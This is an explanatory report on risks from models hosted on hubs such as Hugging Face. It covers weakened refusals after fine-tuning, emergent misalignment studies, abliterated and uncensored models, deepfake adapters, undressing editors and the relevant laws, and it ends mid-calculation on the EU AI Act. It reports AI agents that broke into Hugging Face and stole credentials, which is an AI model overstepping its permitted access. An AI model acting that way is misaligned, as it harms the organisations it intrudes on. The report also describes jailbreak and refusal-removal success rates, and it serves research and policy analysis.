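Users can get part of the benefit without signatures. KIberblick advises teams to record the exact version and hash of a model they have reviewed, use only that file, and review any new version before switching. A team that had done this with a Mir2k model on 25 November would not have received the malicious template the next day. It would still have had the trojan on its disks, because a hash shows only that a file has not changed.

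Signatures would be most valuable if an attacker got control of the Hub itself. In July 2026 OpenAI models acting as agents broke into Hugging Face. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* discusses the incident, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the technical details. The agents stole cloud and other internal credentials, but Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). An intruder who could replace files on the Hub would not need a counterfeit account, since the malicious version would come from the real publisher's page and thousands of servers might download it automatically. If publishers signed their models and kept the keys off the Hub, users could detect the change. Companies that depend on a model can also keep their own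 copy, so that they can keep working if the Hub has to shut down and can check its files against the copy afterwards.

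## Variants that lose their safeguards, by accident or by design

Before releasing a chat model, developers usually train it to decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions or scam emails. These refusals depend on the model's weights, so anyone who changes the weights can weaken the refusals. Some publishers do this deliberately and advertise the result. Others fine-tune a model on medical questions or loan decisions and don't notice that it now refuses less often.

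### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning reduces a model's average error on the examples in its new training data. A typical medical dataset has thousands of examples, each pairing a question with a helpful answer. Forgetting how to refuse doesn't raise the error on any of them, so the training does nothing to prevent it. The examples also train the model to answer rather than refuse.

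A medical adapter can also affect answers on other subjects, because it adds the same correction, BA, to the base model's weights whether the user asks about asthma or explosives. If some of those weights help the model recognise dangerous requests, a correction that improves its medical answers can impair that ability.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on school maths problems, medical questions and general instructions weakened refusals each time. The researchers' training method protects the parts of the model's internal activity involved in refusing. It preserved most refusals but did slightly worse on the new tasks.

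Fine-tuning can also teach a model professional habits that make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety test covering finance, medicine and law, several specialised legal and financial models were among the least safe. Legal models often treated an unethical request as a question from a client in a dispute, and suggested workarounds or a litigation strategy. Such advice may be useful to a lawyer's client, but it is inappropriate when someone wants help hiding money from a court.

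Researchers have known about the problem since 2023, when Meta's Llama models were openly available and OpenAI was selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that customers could damage a model's safeguards without meaning to. Harmful training examples did the most damage, but common, harmless datasets also did some. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), citing Qi et al. and several later papers, reports that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safeguards.

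GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, and most newer experiments use small open-weight models because they are cheap to retrain. The effect may be weaker in the largest current models, but it still matters on the Hub, where most people fine-tune and download small models.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful help to people who ask for it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning models on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also made them behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

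*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of the experiment that trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. None of the model's test answers were misaligned before this training, but 40.7% were afterwards. Its score on a separate honesty test also fell, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it answered reduced the share of misaligned answers to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

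*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Some questions are therefore more likely than others to reveal misalignment, and a developer who tests only a handful may miss it.

Insecure code and risky financial data are both harmful, so a bank that fine-tunes a model on sound advice shouldn't expect this result. But a dataset collected from investment forums could easily contain many reckless tips, and a filter that looks for abuse or violence would probably miss the politely worded ones.

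### Medical and financial variants

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares general chat models with fine-tuned versions on ten categories of high-risk medical question. The table gives the percentage of responses that were unsafe and the percentage that were harmful in a way the user could act on.

| Model | Unsafe | Harmful and actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6 | 1.5 |
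| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 26.9 | 23.9 |

UltraMedical gave unsafe responses about 38 times as often as the general Llama model, while the other medical Llama got only slightly worse. Training a model on medicine therefore doesn't have to ruin its safeguards, and how the model is trained seems to make a large difference. The choice of base model also matters, because Qwen was less safe before any fine-tuning than the other medical Llama was after it. A user who checked only whether fine-tuning had made a model worse could therefore pick the less safe one.

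UltraMedical did better on a different test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) examined whether 72 models would carry out harmful instructions when controlling a robot that cares for patients. It compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from specialisation, though UltraMedical did better than its counterpart. Both results may be right, because refusing to make a robot hurt a patient is a different skill from handling a dangerous question about drugs. But a publisher who ran only the robot test could honestly report that the medical training had improved safety.

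Test results also depend on how the tester asks, and a few obvious requests can miss a model's weaknesses. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested published medical, legal and financial versions of Llama 2 and medical and financial versions of Gemma 2. The medical Llama complied with none of 100 plainly harmful requests. When the researchers manipulated how the model chose its words and left out its usual chat template, 18.4% of attempts succeeded. An automated attack that searches for wording to defeat refusals succeeded 31% of the time.

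Chhabra and colleagues built their own legal and financial tests because few standard ones existed. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 2,000 candidate prompts for each field, then selected by hand 201 for law and 142 for finance. Most publishers of fine-tuned models are unlikely to do that much work.

In *SafeTune* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model for lending on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general safety tests fell by only 4 percentage points, but it refused none of the prompts designed to draw out unlawful discrimination in lending. In 96% of its responses to those prompts, it used a characteristic such as sex or religion to justify a decision. A lender relying on the general tests would probably have missed this and approved the model for lending.

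Publishers may be able to repair a model without retraining it. Chhabra and colleagues' method adjusts the fine-tuned model's weights using information about refusals in the original model. In an early trial on the medical Llama, this cut the success rate of the automated attack from 31% to 4%, although one of the other attacks became slightly more successful. The SafeTune researchers also restored many of the loan model's refusals. Their first attempt, a strong adjustment to the model's later layers, made it much worse at assessing loans, but a gentler adjustment to its early layers did not. A repaired model therefore needs testing in its own field as much as the original fine-tune does.

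### What a company that sells fine-tuning can check

A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, receives the training data and keeps the finished model, so it can notice lost safeguards much more easily than a hub can.

Screening the data is the obvious first step, and it works best on openly harmful examples. It does little to prevent the accidents described above, because a set of ordinary medical questions contains nothing for a toxicity filter to find. A company that rejected every dataset that might weaken refusals would turn away most of its customers. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tries to solve this by scoring individual examples on how much they degrade safety, which could let a company remove the worst ones and keep the rest.

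The company therefore also needs to test the model after training and compare it with the version it started from. A general test is not enough, because the loan model would have passed even if the company rejected any model whose refusal rate had fallen by more than 5 points. Adding examples of refusals to the customer's data might prevent some of the damage, but the examples have to suit each field, and a company with thousands of customers can't easily write them by hand.

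If all of this fails, the company can still monitor the model's answers, filter them or switch the model off, but a hub can't do any of this once a model has been downloaded. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that organisations may reuse fine-tunes from public hubs without repeating the original safety training. The researchers selected models to audit by reading their model cards, which favoured models with good documentation. They kept 14 from two small families for testing, so the audit had to leave out nearly everything on the Hub.

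### How common deliberate removal is

Publishers who deliberately remove a model's refusals call the result "uncensored" or, if they used one popular method, "abliterated". Several teams have counted such models on Hugging Face, but they counted different things.

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Future Internet, 2025), Sokhansanj searched model names, tags and cards for words such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak". The search matched 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. Its terms also included "roleplay" and "unlock", which a publisher might use for a model with its refusals intact, but a keyword search misses any modified model whose publisher didn't advertise the change.

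Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for those unadvertised models with a program that treated descent from an uncensored model, or training on data known to be harmful, as evidence that a model was uncensored. It found 11,598 among 17,104 language models. The researchers checked 84 of these at random and all were uncensored, so probably under 4% of the matches were false. But their definition includes models that never had safeguards. The best known of these is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with 19 million downloads.

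NPR counted only abliterated models and found more than 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WYSU, 2026).

| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching keywords, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
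| NPR | 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" | Over 6,500 |

NPR's comparison with 2024 shows a tenfold rise for one method of removing safeguards. It is a better guide to the trend than the last column, which could be misread as showing a decline. Such models are still a small part of the Hub. The 8,608 repositories that Sokhansanj found were about one in 230 of the more than 2 million models there at the time.

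Their downloads are also modest by the Hub's standards. Sokhansanj found about 43.1 million for the whole collection, while one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Most of the interest was in models people could run at home. The most common size was about 8 billion weights, and more than half the repositories had files for llama.cpp.

The top five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads of these variants, and the top 20 had 85.8%. The most active account had 1,593 repositories. In principle, Hugging Face could therefore cut downloads sharply by acting against a few publishers, at least until somebody uploaded the same files again.

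### What the modified models will do

A label such as "uncensored" may be inaccurate, so Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe prompts. The prompts covered fraud, disinformation, bias and breaches of European or Chinese rules, and most were simple requests that didn't try to trick the model. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to assess the responses. In a sample of 300, its assessment of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time.

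The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Compliance varied between models, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points in the first group and 12.0 in the second. The standard error of the difference is therefore about:

√(11.4² / 20 + 12.0² / 5) ≈ 5.9 percentage points

The 60.8-point gap is ten times as large, so chance differences between models can't plausibly explain it. The 80.0% figure is less reliable as an estimate for all 8,608 repositories, because Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models that looked modified and came from different families, rather than choosing the 20 at random. A random sample would probably have included some "roleplay" models that still refuse.

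The 19.2% average for the five unmodified models is raised by one of them, a DeepSeek version of Qwen, which complied with 39% of the prompts. Without it, the average would be about 14%. Some prompts also tested Chinese rules on matters such as social stability, which a developer elsewhere may never have trained a model to follow. The difference between unmodified and modified models is clearer for harmful instructions, such as writing phishing messages, where compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

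Larger models were not consistently more compliant. One with about 14 billion weights ranked sixth for compliance among those tested, above several much bigger ones. Sokhansanj concludes that publishers can remove a model's refusals without giving up its abilities. The main evidence is that only 3.2% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, which shows that the models still worked but not that they were as capable as before.

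### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face's policy bans content designed to damage systems or access them without permission, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. It also bans hateful content and any sexual material involving minors. Before uploading a model, publishers must take steps to reduce the risk that people will use it to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

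Hugging Face can remove content, suspend accounts, and, if new risks appear, act against material outside the categories its policy lists. Publishers can appeal. The policy was dated 10 April 2025 when ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, last captured it on 21 October 2026.

Researchers and journalists disagree about whether Hugging Face's rules ban models merely for lacking refusals. Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a violation. Stokel-Walker points out that somebody can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for cyberattacks. The second reading fits the wording better. It also fits Hugging Face's practice, since thousands of openly labelled uncensored models remain available. Taken literally, though, the ban on content that generates malicious code could cover almost any good coding model, so Hugging Face has to consider what a model is for.

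That is hard to determine from a file of weights, and a case from 2026 shows the result. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The publisher of that version had removed the model's refusals and advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same publisher still had another version of GLM-5.3 on the Hub, also with its refusals removed. Users had to accept conditions to download it, and the publisher claimed that the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

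Other publishers were still advertising models for cyberattacks. One described a GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and not the others.

Hugging Face may have received a complaint about one and not the rest. Lin and colleagues report that the company doesn't restrict uncensored models in advance and acts only when users report them. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it preferred publishers and users to settle conflicts between themselves and would intervene only when necessary. This can work for a quarrel over a missing credit, but it is a poor way to police ransomware tools because the people who download them have no reason to complain.

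If Hugging Face judges mainly by the description, publishers can also get around the rule easily by deleting the word "offensive" and uploading the same weights again. OpenAI had the same difficulty with "girlfriend" bots in the GPT Store, but it could watch how people used them. Hugging Face would have to run the models and compare them with their parent models to find out whether a renamed version was any different.

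Instead of removing a high-risk model, Hugging Face can make it less visible, make it private or gate access to it. GitHub, which hosts software code, tries to restrict dual-use security material only temporarily. It recommends that publishers of potentially harmful research clearly identify the dangerous parts. This is easier with code than with a model because programmers can read the code.

### Should a hub host them?

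One argument for hosting these models is that researchers need them. People who study extremist propaganda or test a company's defences may need material that an ordinary chatbot would refuse to write. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards can help catch criminals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

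Nobody can check Weidmann's claim, since people run the models on their own computers. Lin and colleagues found 52 web services built on uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play and storytelling, unrestricted chat or help with hacking, and 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Those figures don't show what most users do, because Lin's team was looking for abuse. Even if most users are researchers, requiring approval to download the models could serve many of them without giving everyone else a copy.

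When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July 2026 break-in, they first tried leading commercial models, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack data. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that this did not work, and SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) explains that the models' safeguards had blocked the requests. The company then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

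This is a good argument for open-weight models but a weaker one for removing their refusals. Neither account describes the GLM 5.2 that Hugging Face used as modified, so an ordinary open-weight model was apparently enough. An investigator could still run into a refusal at a bad moment, though. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, is worried about models with their refusals removed but accepts that they are useful for investigating vulnerabilities.

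Weidmann compares a model to a search engine, and his main objection is that a few companies determine what everyone else may ask. He told NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. But unlike a list of search results, a modified model can encourage the user. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, has watched modified models praise a user's plan to build a bomb, and fears what that encouragement could do to somebody isolated.

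One argument against hosting these models is that it offers finished models to everybody, which Woodward distinguishes from a determined criminal removing a model's refusals. Critics of takedowns can reply that there is now little difference. NPR reported that removing refusals can now take a few minutes and that Schwartz put the price of the necessary laptop at about $400. A takedown would therefore mostly stop people who lack the patience or skill to remove the refusals themselves. They may include many impulsive people, so takedowns have some value, but they would do little against organised crime.

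Modified versions make the most difference when the developer's original safeguards were strong. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the unmodified GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but if their figures are roughly right, attackers could get nearly as much help from the original even if every modified GLM-5.3 were deleted.

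Opponents also stress that nobody can recall a published model. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the possible benefits don't outweigh this loss of control. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms. This spread makes a late takedown much less useful and strengthens the case for checking a model before publication.

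So far, there is little public evidence of very serious harm. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Yet by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Zhipu published the weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), which reports the views of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. This is a fair point against claims of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators have little evidence to connect an attack with a model that the attacker ran privately.

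Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker of feeling torn. Arditi wants users to be able to customise a model without removing nearly all of its limits. A security firm could then use a model that analyses malware but still refuses to help build a bomb. Few people who want an uncensored model may settle for that, but it would meet defenders' needs at much lower risk.

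Hubs would probably do best to restrict modified models according to what the base model can do. An 8-billion-weight model without refusals may write an offensive story or a convincing scam email, while a modified GLM-5.3 may write a working attack on a browser. Hugging Face could require approval for modified versions of the few most capable models and leave the thousands of small ones alone unless they broke another rule. Publishers could evade this by leaving the base model's name off the page, but a test that identifies the base model from the weights would catch many of them.

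Base model developers can also leave some dangerous knowledge out of the training data. NPR cites early research in which filtering out material about biological weapons reduced how often a model gave harmful information. A later publisher can't restore that knowledge just by removing refusals. Filtering would work less well for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

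## Image models of real people: Civitai and Hugging Face

Filtering a base model's training data does little to prevent fake images of real people, because anyone can add a missing face later by training an adapter on photographs of that person. The image generator can then make unlimited new pictures of them. People call these pictures deepfakes when they look real. Many are sexual, and the people they depict have rarely agreed to them.

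Civitai, a site for sharing image models that opened in November 2022, was the main source of these adapters until 2025, when it banned them under pressure from payment companies and new laws. Thousands of them then turned up on Hugging Face.

### The Oxford count

For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute used Civitai's API to collect every model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. Publishers could use this tag to indicate that a model depicted an identifiable person. The researchers found 34,439 such models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, an average of about 430 times each. Almost 2,400 of the models had appeared in the final month of that period.

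Not everyone depicted was famous. More than 1,100 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The team took 15,349 versions of two popular families of image generator, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from each model's name and description whether its publisher meant it to depict a real person.

| Site and family | Models examined | Depicting a real person | Share |
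|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Civitai, Flux | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |
| Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Hugging Face, Flux | 1,286 | 186 | 14.5% |

About 96% of the people depicted by the roughly 2,000 models in this table were women. The full collection of 34,439 models looks much the same. Of its 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

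The gap between the two sites is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. On Civitai, the researchers examined only adapters, the files people most often use for this purpose, but on Hugging Face they included other kinds of model. They also left out little-used models, and the two sites count downloads differently.

The number of models meant for sexual images is harder to determine. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and only 46 had the tag "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai's rules gave publishers a good reason to avoid such words, so the tags probably undercount these models. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they could not measure what the models produced. An adapter with an innocent description can also make sexual images if the user combines it with a base model built for pornography.

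Some publishers reported using as few as 20 photographs to make one of these adapters, and someone with an ordinary social media account may well have posted that many. One tutorial advertised that the training took 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

A small group of people made a large share of the models. Of the 2,804 Civitai accounts that had published at least one model, half had published exactly one, while a single account had published 975. Tips don't seem to have been much of a motive, since all 34,439 models together had earned about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents each.

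### Civitai's rules before the ban

During this period, Civitai prohibited showing real people "in any mature or suggestive context" and let them ask the site to remove their likeness. The prohibition covered images on the site, but not images people made with a model after downloading it. A publisher could offer a model of an actress as long as she was clothed in the sample images. Hugging Face's written policy was stricter, since it also banned content published without the consent of the people represented. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any of the model cards they examined, so all of the nearly 200 such models they found on Hugging Face probably broke that rule.

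Civitai could enforce a rule when it wanted to. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse images and removing five to ten models a month. The Oxford team found no models on the site for realistic images of minors. (People who make such models mostly share them in private, so their absence is only partly to Civitai's credit.)

The site also let users post paid requests, which it called bounties. According to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn*, researchers found that most bounties were for adapters rather than images, and that more than half were for sexually explicit content. Among requests for deepfakes, 86% involved adapters. A buyer can use an adapter to make as many images as they like, and so can anyone else if the seller publishes it.

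Civitai made an early change after journalists looked into OctoML, the company that did the computing when visitors generated images on Civitai's website. In late 2023, 404 Media obtained evidence that OctoML's executives thought some of these images "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes the response, which included a new image filter from OctoML. The filter covered only images made on the site, and the number of "Celebrity" models Civitai hosted kept growing through 2024.

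### Payment companies and the 2025 ban

In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to generate the likeness of real people, whether or not they were sexual. It cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Biometric Update reports that around the same time, Civitai's payment processor suspended service because of the site's problem with nonconsensual content.

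Legal pressure and pressure from payment companies arrived together, so nobody outside Civitai can say how much each one mattered, but the payment companies look like the stronger influence. The main American law, which the president signed that same month, requires sites to remove images, not models, so Civitai could have complied without banning any adapters. But a site that can't take card payments has trouble selling anything. Payment companies can also object to a whole kind of content without proving that a particular model broke the law, and Civitai responded by banning an entire category of models.

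Pressure from payment companies is a crude way to regulate a marketplace. These companies answer to their shareholders, rarely have to explain a decision or hear an appeal, and could use the same power against lawful art. But Civitai had kept hosting the models of real people through more than a year of critical press coverage.

In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from the UK, citing the burden of complying with the country's Online Safety Act. The block did very little to protect people in Britain, because anyone abroad could still use the site to make pictures of them.

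Biometric Update, citing MIT Technology Review, notes that requests for deepfakes and the responses to them were still available on Civitai after the ban took effect. The site has also remained important for sexual material in general. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (December 2025) found that sexual AI videos come disproportionately from a small number of models, including Alibaba's Wan 2 series, and that a few sites, including Civitai, distribute most of the variants. That concentration could make enforcement easier, since action by a few model makers and hosts would affect much of the supply.

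### Where the banned models went

Two months after the ban, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about one for every seven "Celebrity" models in the Oxford count, and the share re-uploaded was probably lower because the collection kept growing until the ban. So the ban seems to have removed most of the models from the large public sites, though people who had already downloaded them still had their copies.

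According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, many of the copies came from an organised effort to archive Civitai, and a public search tool made them easy to find by matching the old listings to the new files. A few accounts had uploaded much of the material, and one mentioned the archive in its profile. Transformer also found a model aimed at making sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance, which had been on Hugging Face for almost five months.

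Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report what they found. Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links, and the company removed some of the models but not all. It did not ban the accounts, which were still hosting many similar models that hadn't been on the list.

Removing only what a journalist has listed is a slow way to enforce a policy, especially when so few accounts are responsible. Hugging Face could have checked those accounts' other uploads and compared the hashes of new files with those of files it had already removed.

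In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described more than a dozen adapters, all from one user, for making fake nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. The filenames indicated that the adapters were for a base model used mainly for pornography. Most of the users from the 2025 investigation still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their content was gone. Hugging Face did not respond before publication.

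Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project told WIRED in July 2026 that dozens of models on Hugging Face still named real people. Their sample pictures were suggestive rather than explicit, perhaps because the publishers had realised that nudity might attract moderators.

### Image editors that need no adapter

All of these models depict a particular person, and a moderator can often recognise such a model by its name. An image editor is harder to moderate because it works on any photograph the user supplies, and its page need not mention anyone. It needs one picture instead of 20 and no training.

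For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine editors of this kind on Hugging Face. They were the models behind the Spaces (applications hosted on the site) that Hugging Face's default ranking placed highest for image editing on 25 June. The researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain six-word request to show her topless, and seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

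Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for all the editors on the site, but a visitor would see these nine first. WIRED reports that most were advertised as general image editors, so their developers may never have added a safeguard. The researchers also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces. Only 3%, or about 15, showed any evidence of checking the images they produced, and none checked the requests or photographs that users sent.

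To find out what people were asking for, AI Forensics published its own editing Spaces, which collected requests but never produced an image. They didn't advertise anything sexual. In one week they received 1,081 submissions, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The percentages that AI Forensics published imply these approximate numbers:

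- 789 submissions were sexual (73%).
- 655 of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person (83%), and 95% of the people targeted were women.
- 53 of the sexual submissions targeted a minor (6.7%).

About six in ten of all submissions were therefore attempts to sexualise someone. The share of users who did this may have been lower, since one person could send many requests and may have tried again when the editor returned no picture. A developer who puts an unfiltered image editor online can still expect this use from the first week. Most of the photographs appeared to show ordinary people rather than public figures.

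### How Hugging Face answered

Hugging Face did not answer WIRED's questions about its moderation. Some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, though the two may be unrelated.

On 30 July Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The company had reportedly already acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image editors had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It had also reportedly said that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked what the company had tried, how many such tools it had found and how many it had removed, and requested answers by 20 August.

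Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content.

Paul Bouchaud, a lead researcher at AI Forensics, disagrees with the company and told WIRED that filtering would be easy. The company may be right, though. Outside developers write the programs in Spaces, each program can handle images differently, and some may send them to servers elsewhere, so a single filter for all of them would miss a lot.

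Hugging Face can find out what an editor will do by sending it a test picture, without reading every user's request. On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that does this automatically and had already identified Spaces able to produce such images. A person could check the flagged editors for any that are harmless. Hugging Face's staff could also have tested the nine top-ranked editors by hand in an afternoon.

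Taking down a Space is also more effective than taking down a model file. Running an image model at home requires a suitable computer and some skill, whereas using a Space requires only a browser. If Hugging Face switches off a Space, its users lose the tool at once, and many won't know how to set up a replacement.

### What the laws cover

One approach in American and British law is to punish people for making or sharing an image and require websites to remove it. The other is to ban the tool used to make it.

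The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish or threaten to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a realistic fake. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. CaraComp's *Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that 48 states have their own laws on sexual deepfakes.

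The federal Act requires platforms to take down images. If a model's page on Hugging Face displayed a sexual sample picture of a real woman, she could plausibly use the Act to have the picture removed, but not the model that made it. The 48-hour deadline also starts only after someone has found the picture and reported it. If a user makes such a picture in a Space and keeps it private, the platform has no published image to take down.

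British law goes further. Sharing a sexual deepfake was already illegal there, and by June 2026 making one was too, according to Transformer. Parliament has also passed a law against making, possessing or distributing AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Transformer reported in June that a ban on distributing tools for digitally undressing people had also passed into law but had not yet taken effect, and WIRED wrote in July that the UK planned to have it in place by the end of the year.

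| Law | The image | The model file | The host |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Yes, if someone publishes it or threatens to | No | Must remove reported images within 48 hours |
| Offences of making and sharing deepfakes (UK) | Yes | No | Has duties to deal with illegal content under the Online Safety Act |
| Offence for child abuse image tools (UK) | Older laws already ban the images | Yes, if designed for that purpose | Possibly, if it knows what it is distributing |
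| Offence for undressing tools (UK) | Other offences cover it | Yes, if designed for that purpose | Possibly, once the offence is in force |

The British offences are a fairly good fit for the adapters that Transformer found, because a file named after a politician and made for a pornographic base model has an obvious purpose. They don't fit the seven image editors well, because a general editor can change the colour of a sofa or undress a stranger, and its developer can truthfully say it wasn't designed for the second. Stan makes a similar objection to the EU's planned ban on undressing apps, since a tool on Hugging Face doesn't have to be an app. A law could close this gap by requiring anyone who runs an image editor for the public to take reasonable steps to stop it from undressing people, whatever its developer intended. For Spaces, that duty could fall on Hugging Face as well as on the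 developer, because the company runs the site and ranks the tools.

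## Who answers for a derivative: the EU AI Act and other proposals

Deepfake laws cover a narrow range of images and tools. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is much broader. It puts most of its duties for models on the "provider", so anyone who changes a model and passes it on needs to know whether that makes them a provider.

A provider is a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a first upload to a public hub puts a model on the market, and the provider is the uploader, not the hub. But only supply "in the course of a commercial activity" counts, so many hobbyists may fall outside the Act.

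The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, however many operations its training took.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when changing someone else's model makes a person its provider. Under the guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most advanced models. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission adds a rule of thumb that a modification is big enough if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

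The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

For many language models, the number of operations in training is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to process the text and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

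A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore took:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If a developer fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, the calculation is:

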